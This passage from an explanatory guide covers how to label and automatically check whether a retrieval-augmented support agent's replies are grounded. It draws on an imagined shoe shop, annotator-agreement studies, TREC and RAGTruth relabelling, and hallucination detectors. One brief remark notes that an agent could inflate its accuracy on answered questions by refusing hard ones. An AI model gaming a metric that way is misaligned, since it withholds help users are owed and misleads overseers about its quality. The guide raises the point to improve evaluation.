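F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the cases in which the grader correctly gives that label, FP those in which it gives the label wrongly, and FN those in which it wrongly withholds it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, this gives both labels equal weight even when one is much rarer. The useless checker from the first section, which called all 200 claims supported, had 80% raw agreement, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

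GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 of the judgements, it scored 0.707, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 compared with 0.672 for physicians. So an automatic grader can agree with a physician about as well as another physician does. That is a modest standard, given how often physicians disagree, and it doesn't show that the grader is right when they do. The test also covers only the 34 shared criteria, not the thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations.

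Two graders with similar agreement are not interchangeable. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma scored the same model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on the consensus criteria, but was more lenient on the criteria for single conversations. A constant correction can't remove this difference, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same grader.

A newer design tests the grader on the rubric it will use. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics independently judged 159 answers. The researchers compared each physician with the shared judgement of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The automatic grader passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included their average. The second condition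 is generous because a smaller test widens the interval, making it easier to pass.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Later events sometimes show whether an answer was right. If the agent tells a customer that a pair of shoes can still be returned and the warehouse then rejects the parcel, the shop has strong evidence of an error. Collecting these labels takes little work once the systems are connected, but they arrive weeks late and only for customers who acted on the answer. Whether a support ticket is reopened is weaker evidence, because a customer may reopen one to ask a new question or leave one closed after giving up.

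Datadog builds its labels from incidents in which somebody eventually found the cause. This account comes from Barton, an engineer at the company, and has had no outside checks. Staff first wrote labels by hand from Datadog's own alerts, which took too many engineering hours. The team then began using customers' feedback on the agent's investigations, and the rate of new labels rose about tenfold. A comment such as "it was slow" doesn't identify a cause, so the agent now combines the feedback with monitoring data and drafts an account of what went wrong. People review and refine the drafts, and have become less involved as confidence in the process has grown. The time to validate a label fell by more than 95% in one week.

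The saving carries a risk, because the system under test helps to produce the labels it is tested against. If it misdiagnoses a type of failure during an investigation, it may repeat the mistake in the label. Barton reports that the team compared the agent's accounts with human judgements and that labels with low confidence scores go to a person, but gives no agreement figures. The team also looks for hard cases and negative feedback when it adds labels. This is sensible for improving the agent, but it makes the pass rate on these labels different from the success rate customers experience.

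### Why thumbs-up ratings are weak labels

Collecting user ratings costs almost nothing, but few users give them, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly answers are good. If 1% of customers who get a good answer leave a rating, and 10% of those who get a bad one do, the shop receives 90 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Its approval rate would be 47%, even though 90% of the answers are good and every rating is accurate.

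*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that 34% of ratings in one deployed system were positive, while the system's estimated true quality was 83%. The 83% figure comes from a statistical correction rather than from people labelling a random sample, so it is not firm evidence of the system's quality.

Their simulation, a more controlled test, took a public dataset of model answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, and generated sparse ratings whose frequency depended on the topic and on whether the user was satisfied. As they varied the strength of this bias, the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model with rough prior information about how often each kind of user responds was off by 4 to 13 points, and models without that information were off by 22 to 33.

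Agents of different quality can receive the same ratings. The shop's 90 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down could also come from an agent that is right 47% of the time, if 1.9% of all customers responded. More ratings wouldn't show how often the agent is right, but experts' labels on a random sample of answers would.

Users also often can't tell whether an answer is right. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the correct ones. The experiment deliberately used questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so wrong answers won't usually be more convincing than correct ones. But the shop's customers are in a similar position, since they don't know the returns period when they ask about it.

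Satisfaction also depends on more than whether an answer is correct. A customer may give a correct answer of "14 days" a thumbs down because they dislike the rule. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of personalized research reports users had disliked. The models had the same background material as the users, but did no better than always guessing the more common label.

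Written follow-ups such as "no, I meant the sale shoes" are more informative, but automatic methods often miss them. The detector in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found 69% of the feedback in one test set and 36% in another where feedback was more frequent. Complaints and ratings are therefore best used for choosing which traces an expert should read, as in the targeted samples described earlier.

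### What the labelling guide has to settle

The shop needs a written guide so that two graders give the same reply the same label. Pass or fail is usually better than a five-point scale, which leaves each grader to guess what a 3 means. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users' explicit ratings were much more lenient than their comments in interviews, and the two were only weakly correlated. A pass or fail label can still leave out a lot, so graders should also record the reason.

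For partial answers, the guide can list the facts a reply must include to pass. People and models use a middle category, such as "partially present", differently. On the edited lists in TREC 2024, human assessors gave that label to 6.6% of nuggets and GPT-4o gave it to 18.7%. It is better to split a condition such as "unworn and in the original box" into two facts, each either present or absent.

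Refusals need their own label. Joren and colleagues sort replies into correct, abstaining and "hallucinated", their term for any wrong answer. Suppose 150 of the shop's 200 replies are correct, 30 are wrong and 20 are refusals. The agent is right on 75% of all questions and 83% of those it answers. It could raise the second figure by refusing difficult questions, so the shop should report both.

Some questions have no answer, such as when a discontinued shoe will be back in stock. The right reply explains that, and a grader shouldn't count it as a refusal. If a customer asks where to send shoes "since you allow 60 days", an address alone is inadequate because it doesn't correct the false premise. The guide should also state when the agent should ask a clarifying question. Of HealthBench's seven groups of cases, physicians disagreed most on those about seeking more context, at 30.0%.

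### Graders change their criteria as they read

Nobody can write the whole labelling guide in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept changing those criteria as they graded, which the paper calls "criteria drift".

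Participants' criteria drifted as they added new ones for new kinds of mistakes and reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. One of the two also knowingly failed outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The study shows that drift happens, but it was small and used sessions of about an hour on a supplied task, so it can't establish how much drift changes an error rate.

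Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond inexperienced graders and short sessions. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* reports that showing its system to real users revealed aspects of personalization that its offline evaluation had missed. Datadog at first scored only the agent's final conclusion. Once its labels described the full chain of causes, it also scored how deeply the agent had investigated. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases even though the criteria were already fixed, which limits what a better guide can achieve.

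One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should have to read at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The shop can use such a batch to draft its guide, then finalize the wording and label the batch again along with the remaining traces. If a later change is unavoidable, the guide needs a new version number and the old traces need relabelling, because otherwise a change in the error rate may only reflect the new rules.

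### Did the documents contain enough to answer?

An answer may be incorrect because the search missed the returns page or because the model misread it, so the shop can't tell from the label "incorrect" what to repair. A second label, for whether the retrieved text is sufficient, separates these cases. Joren and colleagues call the text sufficient if it allows a plausible, definitive answer to the question. That answer doesn't have to be true, so a grader can apply the label without knowing the right answer or seeing the agent's reply. Incomplete or contradictory text is insufficient. If the agent retrieves one page that gives 30 days for returns and another that gives 14, the text is sufficient only if it also shows which rule applies.

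To test whether a model could assign this label, they labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand. Given instructions and one example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels, with a 95% Wilson interval of 87% to 96% because the sample was small. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched 81%, but this method only works when a reference answer is available.

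They then used Gemini to label about 1,450 questions from three public datasets and compared the labels with the answers of several models of the time. In one dataset, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text. The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text correctly, partly by using knowledge from training and partly by guessing, for instance on yes/no questions. Some of these cases were labelling errors. The models did better with sufficient text, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

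Retrieval also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. These models are old now, but the combination of labels is still useful. The shop can identify most faults from it if it also records whether the reply is supported.

| Retrieved text | Reply | Where to look first |
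|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Wrong and unsupported | The writing: the model misread or ignored the text |
| Sufficient | Wrong but supported | The document, which may be out of date |
| Sufficient | Refusal | The writing: the model was too cautious |
| Insufficient | Wrong | The search, and also the writing, because the model should have declined |
| Insufficient | Refusal | The search only |
| Insufficient | Correct | Training knowledge, a lucky guess or a labelling error |

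The last row matters even though the customer got a good answer, because the agent may fail on the same question once the policy changes.

Text can be labelled "insufficient" either because the search program missed the right page or because no page answers the question. Suppose 12 of the shop's 20 wrong answers followed insufficient text. Somebody who knows the help pages should look for each answer in the whole collection. If they find it in nine cases, better search could fix those. For the other three, somebody has to write a page that answers the question.

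## Labelling claims as supported or unsupported: how reliable people are

Trained people make many mistakes when judging whether a reply is supported, even though the task requires only the trace. Two of them sometimes agree only because both overlooked the same thing.

### One reply, labelled step by step

Suppose the passage from the returns page reads "You can return shoes within 30 days of delivery. We refund returns as store credit", and the order record shows delivery on 3 May. The agent tells the customer, "You can return your shoes until 2 June, and we'll put the money back on your card. Every branch accepts returns. I hope this helps!"

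The labeller first splits the reply into claims, ideally before reading the passages, so that the passages don't influence how the claims are worded. The reply's first sentence contains two claims, one about the deadline and one about the refund. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule in an automatic checker, where the language model sees only the answer while splitting it.

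For each claim, the annotator then searches the passages, marks the words that support or contradict it, and chooses a label. For their TRIVIA+ dataset, Chen and colleagues at Amazon gave annotators four labels, including "supplementary" for remarks that aren't relevant to the question.

| Claim | Evidence marked | Label |
|---|---|---|
| You can return your shoes until 2 June | "within 30 days of delivery"; delivery on 3 May | Supported |
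| We'll put the money back on your card | "as store credit" | Contradicted |
| Every branch accepts returns | None | Not Mentioned |
| I hope this helps! | None | Supplementary |

Finally, the reply gets the strictest label given to any part of it, as the Gettysburg answer did earlier. "Contradicted" is stricter than "Not Mentioned", and both count as unsupported. This reply is therefore unsupported, although it gives the right deadline.

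Splitting sentences into claims avoids a common source of confusion, which is sentences that the documents support only in part. For *RAGBench* (2024), GPT-4-turbo labelled each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, and relabelled it up to three times if the results conflicted. Under 2% of the data still conflicted at the end, mostly because of partly supported sentences. *RAGBench* counts these as unsupported, so if a sentence gives the right deadline but also makes an unsupported claim, the label hides that the deadline was right.

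Marking the evidence lets a second person check a label quickly and makes it easier to notice claims that almost match the source. In one example from the guidelines by Chen and colleagues, an answer gives a bank's share price "today, August 08, 2024" as 39.53. The article contains that price, but its timestamp is 1 August, so the right label is "Contradicted". In another, the answer states that a water polo team scored on 3 of 5 attempts, but the retrieved text breaks off after "scoring on 3". The right label is "Not Mentioned", even if the rest of the sentence is plausible.

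"Not Mentioned" is the hardest label to check because there is no passage to mark. Both the labeller and anyone who reviews the label have to read all the retrieved text to be sure.

The strictest-label rule also magnifies mistakes. If labellers wrongly reject 5% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, they will reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of fully grounded replies with five claims. The shop should keep each claim's label as well as the overall label for the reply.

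### How often trained annotators were right

Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators, all fluent in English, in two rounds, and audited their work for systematic errors. After training, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time.

The second figure is lower than it would be if people made mistakes independently, so people evidently make the same mistakes on some items. If mistakes were independent and there were only two possible labels, two people who are each right 77% of the time would agree on the right label for 0.77² = 59% of the items and on the wrong one for 0.23² = 5%. The labels they agreed on would then be right about 92% of the time. With four labels the percentage would be even higher, because two people who are both wrong might choose different labels.

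Chen and colleagues suspect that long documents were the cause. The source text averaged 9,300 characters, and the longest had 94,000. They had also chosen answers that shared few words with the reference answer, to collect more hallucinations, so the 35% of answers in TRIVIA+ that were unfaithful is not an estimate of how often agents fail. The shop's traces may be easier to label.

For about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two were added. This focuses effort on disputed sentences, but if the first two annotators make the same mistake, nobody rechecks the sentence. For the remaining data, Chen and colleagues dropped several weak annotators and had three people label everything. On items with three votes, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was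 0.46. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reports similar values, 0.39 to 0.55, for three annotators on three tasks, even after a pilot with 17 annotators and a revision of the guidelines.

Mistakes at this level don't cancel out when the shop calculates an error rate. Suppose 10% of the agent's claims are unsupported, and a labeller is right 77% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. The labeller will correctly mark 7.7% of all claims as unsupported and wrongly mark another 20.7%, so the reported rate will be about 28%. Taking the majority of three such labellers with independent mistakes would lower it only to about 21%. Wrong labels also distort tests of automatic checkers, as Chen and colleagues found. People are probably more accurate on short, plain help pages, but the shop has to measure that.

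### Finding the weak annotators

If nobody knows the right labels, it isn't obvious which annotators are weak. Chen and colleagues identified them with a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It uses only the votes, and works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each claim as a provisional right answer.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with these answers, to estimate how often the annotator labels supported claims as supported and unsupported claims as unsupported.
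3. Work out new probabilities for the right label of each claim, giving more weight to the votes of reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

The formula for step 3 is

P(k | votes) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(vⱼ | k).

Here πₖ is the estimated share of claims whose right label is k, and θⱼ(vⱼ | k) is the chance that annotator j casts the vote vⱼ when the right label is k. Suppose 80% of claims are supported. Annotator A is careful, rejecting 90% of unsupported claims and only 5% of supported ones. B and C accept nearly everything, including 95% of supported claims and 60% of unsupported ones. On the claim about the card refund, A votes "unsupported" and the other two vote "supported". The two products are

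supported: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.036

unsupported: 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.065

The probability that the claim is unsupported is 0.065 / (0.036 + 0.065), or about 64%, although the majority accepted it. A "supported" vote from B or C carries little information because they cast it so readily.

The method needs at least three labellers per claim. Two labellers choosing between two labels produce four combinations of votes, and so three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: the share of supported claims, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each labeller. The model also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If B and C both misread "store credit" in the same way, the model counts their shared mistake as two pieces of evidence, and may estimate that A is the least accurate. Chen and colleagues used the method only to decide which labellers to drop,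 and took the final labels from majority votes.

### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The largest comparison of people and a model on this task comes from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track at the TREC evaluation conference. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 11,000 human labels, covering answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics. Trained assessors from NIST read each sentence with the first passage it cited and chose "full support", "partial support" or "no support". GPT-4o labelled the same pairs.

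On 22 topics, the assessors labelled from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time. On the other 14, they could see and edit GPT-4o's label, and agreement rose to 72%. Based on how often each label was used, chance agreement is about 34% from scratch and 35% with editing, so kappa is about 0.33 and 0.57. Most of the disagreement comes from GPT-4o being more lenient. When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for 18%.

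A low match doesn't show who was wrong, so Thakur and colleagues drew 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed and had another person label them from scratch. On the topics without editing, this independent judge agreed with the assessor 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time, and chose the third label in the remaining 18%. On the topics with editing, the judge agreed with the assessor 37% of the time and with GPT-4o 52% of the time.

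Some of the assessors' mistakes were oversights. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues found that assessors tended to miss statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Occasionally an assessor accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already knew it was true.

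The re-judging is good evidence that the assessors' labels contain many errors, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o is better at the task. It relied on one judge, whose tendencies differed from both the assessors' and GPT-4o's. The judge chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, whereas GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half. The re-judging also excluded every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, where both could be wrong. The results put a rough upper limit on human agreement. Even if the judge had accepted every label that the assessors and GPT-4o shared, the judge and the assessors would have agreed on only about 70% of the pairs from the from-scratch topics (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.31).

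The rise from 56% to 72% may partly reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The most severe disagreements, in which GPT-4o chose "full support" and the assessor "no support", were about as common with editing (6.3%) as without (5.9%). All other mismatches together fell from about 38% to 22%. Anchoring would produce this pattern if people corrected plainly wrong labels but left debatable ones alone. But a suggested label may also improve people's judgments by making them look again for a sentence they missed. The two sets of topics also differed, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with editing. To separate these effects, the shop could randomly hide the suggested label for half of the claims and include some wrong suggestions among the rest to see how often people accept them.

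In the 2025 round, the sentences were labelled by a different model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, and assessors worked on 17 topics. Upadhyay and colleagues compare each system's average score, counting partial support as half. Nearly every system again scored higher with the model's labels than with the assessors', but the size of the difference varied widely. One system scored 78% with human labels and 82% with the model's, while another scored 48% and 79%. The overall ranking of systems was still similar.

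Sometimes there aren't enough people to label everything. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a related evaluation, with documents in several languages, that needed 25,032 support labels. People supplied about 17,000, and GPT-5 Mini filled in the other 7,961. The organizers were not satisfied with the model's accuracy, but it was similar to the agreement they found when they checked a small sample of assessments themselves. The judgement file NIST published records whether a person or the model assigned each label, so anyone can recalculate the scores without the model's labels. The shop should also record who or what assigned each label.

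### What two annotators missed in RAGTruth

High agreement between annotators can also be misleading. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six models, and its labels looked very reliable. Hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked each unsupported stretch of text, or span. Two people labelled every answer independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. If each flagged about 43% of the answers, as in the final dataset, kappa for whole answers is about 0.83, far above the other figures in this section.

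Yu and colleagues later relabelled the 2,675 answers in the test set. A language model compared each answer with its source and flagged the 1,546 (58%) where its result differed from the original labels. Two team members then independently reviewed every flagged answer and discussed their disagreements, which left fewer than 0.5% of the cases in dispute. They found at least one unsupported span in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as having none. The number of answers with a hallucination rose by a factor of 1.68, which implies an increase from roughly 37% of the answers to 62%.

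Across all the changed answers, the reviewers added 3,540 spans.

| Kind of error | Share of added spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 39% | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another, and the answer calls it a "common route". |
| Wrong number or logic | 25% | In the source, 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill. In the answer, 100 passengers and 5 crew did. |
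| Inference stated as fact | 18% | The source discusses whether a student fraternity could prove financial harm in court, and the answer states that it can't. |
| Prior knowledge | 8% | The source names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the answer changes this to the more usual "John Doe". |
| Other | 10% | |

These errors are easy to miss because the answers read well and most of the words match the source, but similar ones could cost the shop money. For example, if the page reads "we usually refund within five days" and the agent drops "usually", it promises a deadline that the shop did not guarantee.

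The relabelling also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that a model had objected to every answer they saw, so anchoring is a concern here too. The paper gives 1,546 both as the number of flagged answers and as the number whose labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers never rejected a flag entirely. That would be surprising, because *LEMON* (2026) used a different language model to label more answers in the style of RAGTruth and found that the model's main fault was flagging text that was fine. Yu and colleagues also used the new labels to test their own checker, and labels that a language model helped to produce may favour checkers built on language models.

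The team checked only 70 of the 1,129 unflagged answers and found the labels over 98% accurate, which means at most one was wrong. With one error in 70, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate extends to 7.7%, which would mean about 87 wrong labels among the 1,129.

Another relabelling, RAGTruth++, provides separate evidence that the original labels were incomplete. Two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. How many errors were missed depends on how strict the reviewers are, but strictness alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold increase. The original annotators agreed so often partly because they overlooked the same errors.

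### What counts as the truth when careful people disagree

When annotators disagree, one can settle on a single label or keep all the votes. One argument for a single label is that many disagreements come from mistakes. For example, a disagreement about Swift's and Jonas's ages ends once somebody points to the sentence that gives them. The shop also needs a single label because it must either rewrite a page or leave it alone. Yu and colleagues' reviewers resolved nearly all of their disagreements, which suggests that discussion usually works, although one person may simply have given in to the other.

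Keeping the individual votes can help because some claims have more than one reasonable reading. If the page reads "returns within 30 days" and the agent tells the customer to "send the shoes back within 30 days", one careful labeller may accept this while another objects that the parcel might have to arrive by then. A single label would hide the page's ambiguity, which is probably the most useful thing the shop could learn from this claim.

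In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models rated how well evidence supported answers about biomedical claims. At least three of the four gave the same rating for only 45% of the answers. The study leaves the students' disagreements unresolved instead of using a model to break ties, and its main results cover only the items on which both students agreed. This avoids giving the disputed items an arbitrary label, but it probably also removes the hardest cases, so an error rate from the remaining items may be too low.

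The rule for combining people's labels can noticeably change the result. Suppose five people each label the same 100 claims. All five label 80 claims supported and 10 unsupported, and they split three to two in favor of supported on the other 10. The rate of unsupported claims is 10% by majority vote, 14% by the average share of "unsupported" votes, and 20% if every divided claim counts as unsupported.

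A reasonable compromise is to correct mistakes but keep real differences in reading. The marked evidence helps to tell them apart. If labellers change their minds when they see the sentence that a colleague marked, they had made a mistake. If both have seen the same sentence and still disagree, the claim is borderline and should keep that label. The shop can then choose a rule for such cases, for example that a deadline counts as supported only if the page makes clear what must happen by then. Collecting more votes can't replace this decision about how strict to be. Niu and colleagues similarly counted statements that may be true but aren't in the source as hallucinations, but gave them an extra mark so that a user with a different standard can exclude them.

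### A labelling procedure

For the 200 replies from the shop's weekly sample, with about five claims each, the following procedure is practical:

1. Have everyone label the same 50 practice claims, from replies outside the sample. Compare the results, fix the unclear rules in the guide, and repeat with new claims if people still disagree often.
2. Split the sampled replies into claims before anyone opens the passages. Keep hedges, dates and conditions in the wording.
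3. Have two people label each claim independently, without seeing a model's label. They mark the evidence for "Supported" and "Contradicted", and choose "Not Mentioned" only after reading all the retrieved text and tool results.
4. Give each disagreement to a third person, along with the evidence that both labellers marked but without their names. The third person corrects mistakes and labels the claim "borderline" if both readings are reasonable. If two people are each right about 77% of the time, as in TRIVIA+, they may disagree on some 350 of the 1,000 claims.
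5. Have somebody recheck a random 100 of the claims that both people accepted. If this turns up more than a few errors, recheck all of them. A language model can suggest where to look, but the reviewer should receive flagged and unflagged claims mixed together, without knowing which are which.
6. Give each reply its strictest label, and store the claim labels, the original votes and who or what made each one.
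7. Report the unsupported rate twice, with borderline claims counted first as supported and then as unsupported. Next to it, give the two labellers' agreement before any discussion, and the share of errors found in step 5.

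## Automatic checks of support and how well they match people

The shop's people can label about 200 replies a week. A checker can label all 10,000 overnight, but its labels are useful only if they resemble those careful people would give. How closely checkers match people varies widely across published tests, partly because the tests cover different kinds of errors and partly because some of the tests' labels are wrong.

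### From a reply to a label

Most checkers follow roughly the same steps as a human labeller:

1. Extract the claims. A language model or a set of rules splits the reply, so "You can return your shoes until 2 June, and we'll put the money back on your card" becomes two claims.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "We'll put the money back on your card" becomes "The shop refunds returned shoes to the customer's card". Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o do this together with the first step, then used a second prompt to find the words in the answer behind each claim.
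3. Find evidence. A search picks the sentences closest to the claim. If the retrieved text is short, the checker can read all of it instead.
4. Judge entailment. A model estimates, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the evidence supports the claim, and a threshold turns the number into a label.
5. Aggregate. A formula combines the labels into one result for the reply.

A mistake in any of the first three steps can look like a mistake by the agent. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) split answers with fixed rules, which left a woman's arrest date and her possible 15-year prison term in a single claim. The source gave the prison term but not the date, so deleting the claim also removed something the source supported. An extractor can also drop a qualifier, such as "usually" from "we usually refund within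 five days", and the checker then flags a sentence the agent copied correctly.

The evidence search can miss the support for a claim that rests on two documents. The date 2 June, for example, follows only from the order record and the returns page together. The search can also make a false claim look supported by missing an exception. If it finds "within 30 days of delivery" but not the line that limits sale items to 14 days, the checker will pass a false deadline for sale shoes.

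### One score for many claims

The most common way to aggregate is a simple ratio:

support score = supported claims / all claims

Min and colleagues popularized the ratio of supported claims to total claims in 2023 with FActScore, which checked generated biographies against Wikipedia. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit from the same year, computes this ratio against the retrieved passages under the name "faithfulness". If the reply about the shoes also says that every branch accepts returns, it scores 1/3, because the passages support only one of its three claims, the deadline.

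Agents that average 95% supported claims can differ widely in how many of their replies are fully grounded. Suppose an agent writes 100 replies of ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. If the unsupported claims occur independently, about 60 replies are fully grounded, as calculated earlier. If each is in a different reply, 50 are. If they are all in five replies for which the search failed completely, 95 are. The shop should therefore report the share of fully grounded replies next to the average.

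The score also depends on how claims are weighted. Suppose one reply has two claims, both supported, and another has 18, of which nine are supported. Averaging the two replies' scores gives 75%, while pooling their claims gives 11 out of 20, or 55%. The extractor can change the score too. If it also lists "the customer bought shoes" and "the customer can return them" as claims, the score for the same reply about the shoes rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

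### Three families of checker

Small entailment models need the least compute of the automatic checks. They take a piece of evidence and a claim, and return a score for how well the evidence supports the claim. Fadeeva and colleagues used one called AlignScore, which took about half a second per answer in their tests. Their results got worse when they replaced the score with a yes or no, which loses useful information about partly supported claims.

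The second family consists of general language models with a prompt, usually called judges. Mulakkayala and colleagues asked a model called Qwen-2.5-32B whether the source supported a claim, and turned the probabilities of its two possible replies into a score:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

A judge can follow the shop's own labelling guide, but its labels depend on the question in the prompt. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers for truth. They then had seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, label the same answers using different prompts, some about whether short reference answers supported everything in the answer and others about whether it contained anything false. For most combinations of a judge and a model that wrote the answers, asking about truth brought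 the labels closer to the person's and reduced the excess of false alarms. The shop, however, needs to check support. If it asks the judge whether a reply is "accurate", the judge may accept the true but unsupported remark about branches, so the prompt should state that true additions count as unsupported.

Checkers in the third family read the source and the whole answer and mark the unsupported words directly, without an extraction step. LettuceDetect, for example, learned to do this from the human labels in RAGTruth. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to copy out the answer with tags around unsupported names, numbers and noun phrases. The training labels come from a program that compares each phrase's wording, meaning and numbers with the evidence, and tests whether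 the match survives small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence. A checker like this may miss errors in how phrases relate to each other. For example, it could miss the error in "customers have 30 days to return electronics" because "electronics" and "30 days" both appear on the shop's returns page, even though the limit for electronics is 14 days.

Other detectors, such as *LEMON*, read the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, which many commercial models don't expose.

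### Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones

Chen and colleagues compared six detectors on several datasets, including TRIVIA+, whose human labels the previous section described. Three of the detectors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, each with a different prompt. Two used SelfCheckGPT, each with a different model. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other generated answers, on the theory that invented details vary between answers. The sixth was Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on labelled examples. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the differences between datasets are still informative.

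The table gives F1 scores for finding unfaithful answers. Only HaluEval has planted errors, which GPT-3.5 wrote on instruction.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.621 |
| Claude judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 | 0.594 |
| Claude judge with optimized prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.670 | 0.535 |
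| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.614 | 0.506 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.504 |

Part of the gap comes from F1, which rises when more answers are unfaithful. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 on HaluEval, where half the answers are unfaithful, and 0.52 on TRIVIA+, where 35% are. This can't explain why the fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on HaluEval and no better than the others on TRIVIA+. It probably learned to recognize how GPT-3.5 writes a deliberately wrong answer. The shop would have the same problem if it tested a checker by changing "30 days" to "60 days" in some replies, because the checker might find every such change and still miss a dropped "usually".

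The plain Claude judge did best on TRIVIA+. It caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful.

Every detector did worse when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters. The fine-tuned model fell from 0.725 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.504, about what flagging everything would achieve if the share of unfaithful answers were the same. The plain judge fell less, from 0.712 to 0.621. Some of the drop may come from errors in the test labels, since people also struggle with long documents. The shop's help pages are short, but ten retrieved together can easily exceed 5,000 characters, so the shop should look at long and short traces separately.

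### Letting a model write the answer key

Testing one checker against another's labels saves money but can inflate its score. Chen and colleagues measured this by replacing the human test labels with labels from a language-model judge, which were right 74.9% of the time. The F1 of the Claude judge with three examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, and its accuracy from 74% to 93%, although the judge itself hadn't improved. The replacement labels apparently came from the plain Claude judge, whose accuracy was also 74.9%, so the two judges shared most of their mistakes. The fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 rose only from 0.663 to 0.708, and its accuracy fell.

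Human mistakes did not inflate the judge's score in this way. When the team replaced 15% of the labels with those of dissenting annotators, or flipped 15% at random, the same judge scored between 0.61 and 0.68.

An agent and its judge can make the same mistake because they learned the same thing in training. If both learned that shops usually refund to the card, the agent may write that a particular shop does, and the judge may overlook that the shop's page offers only store credit. A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. A direct test is to remove the supporting sentence from the passages and run the judge again on the same claim. If the judge still labels the claim as supported, it isn't relying on the passages.

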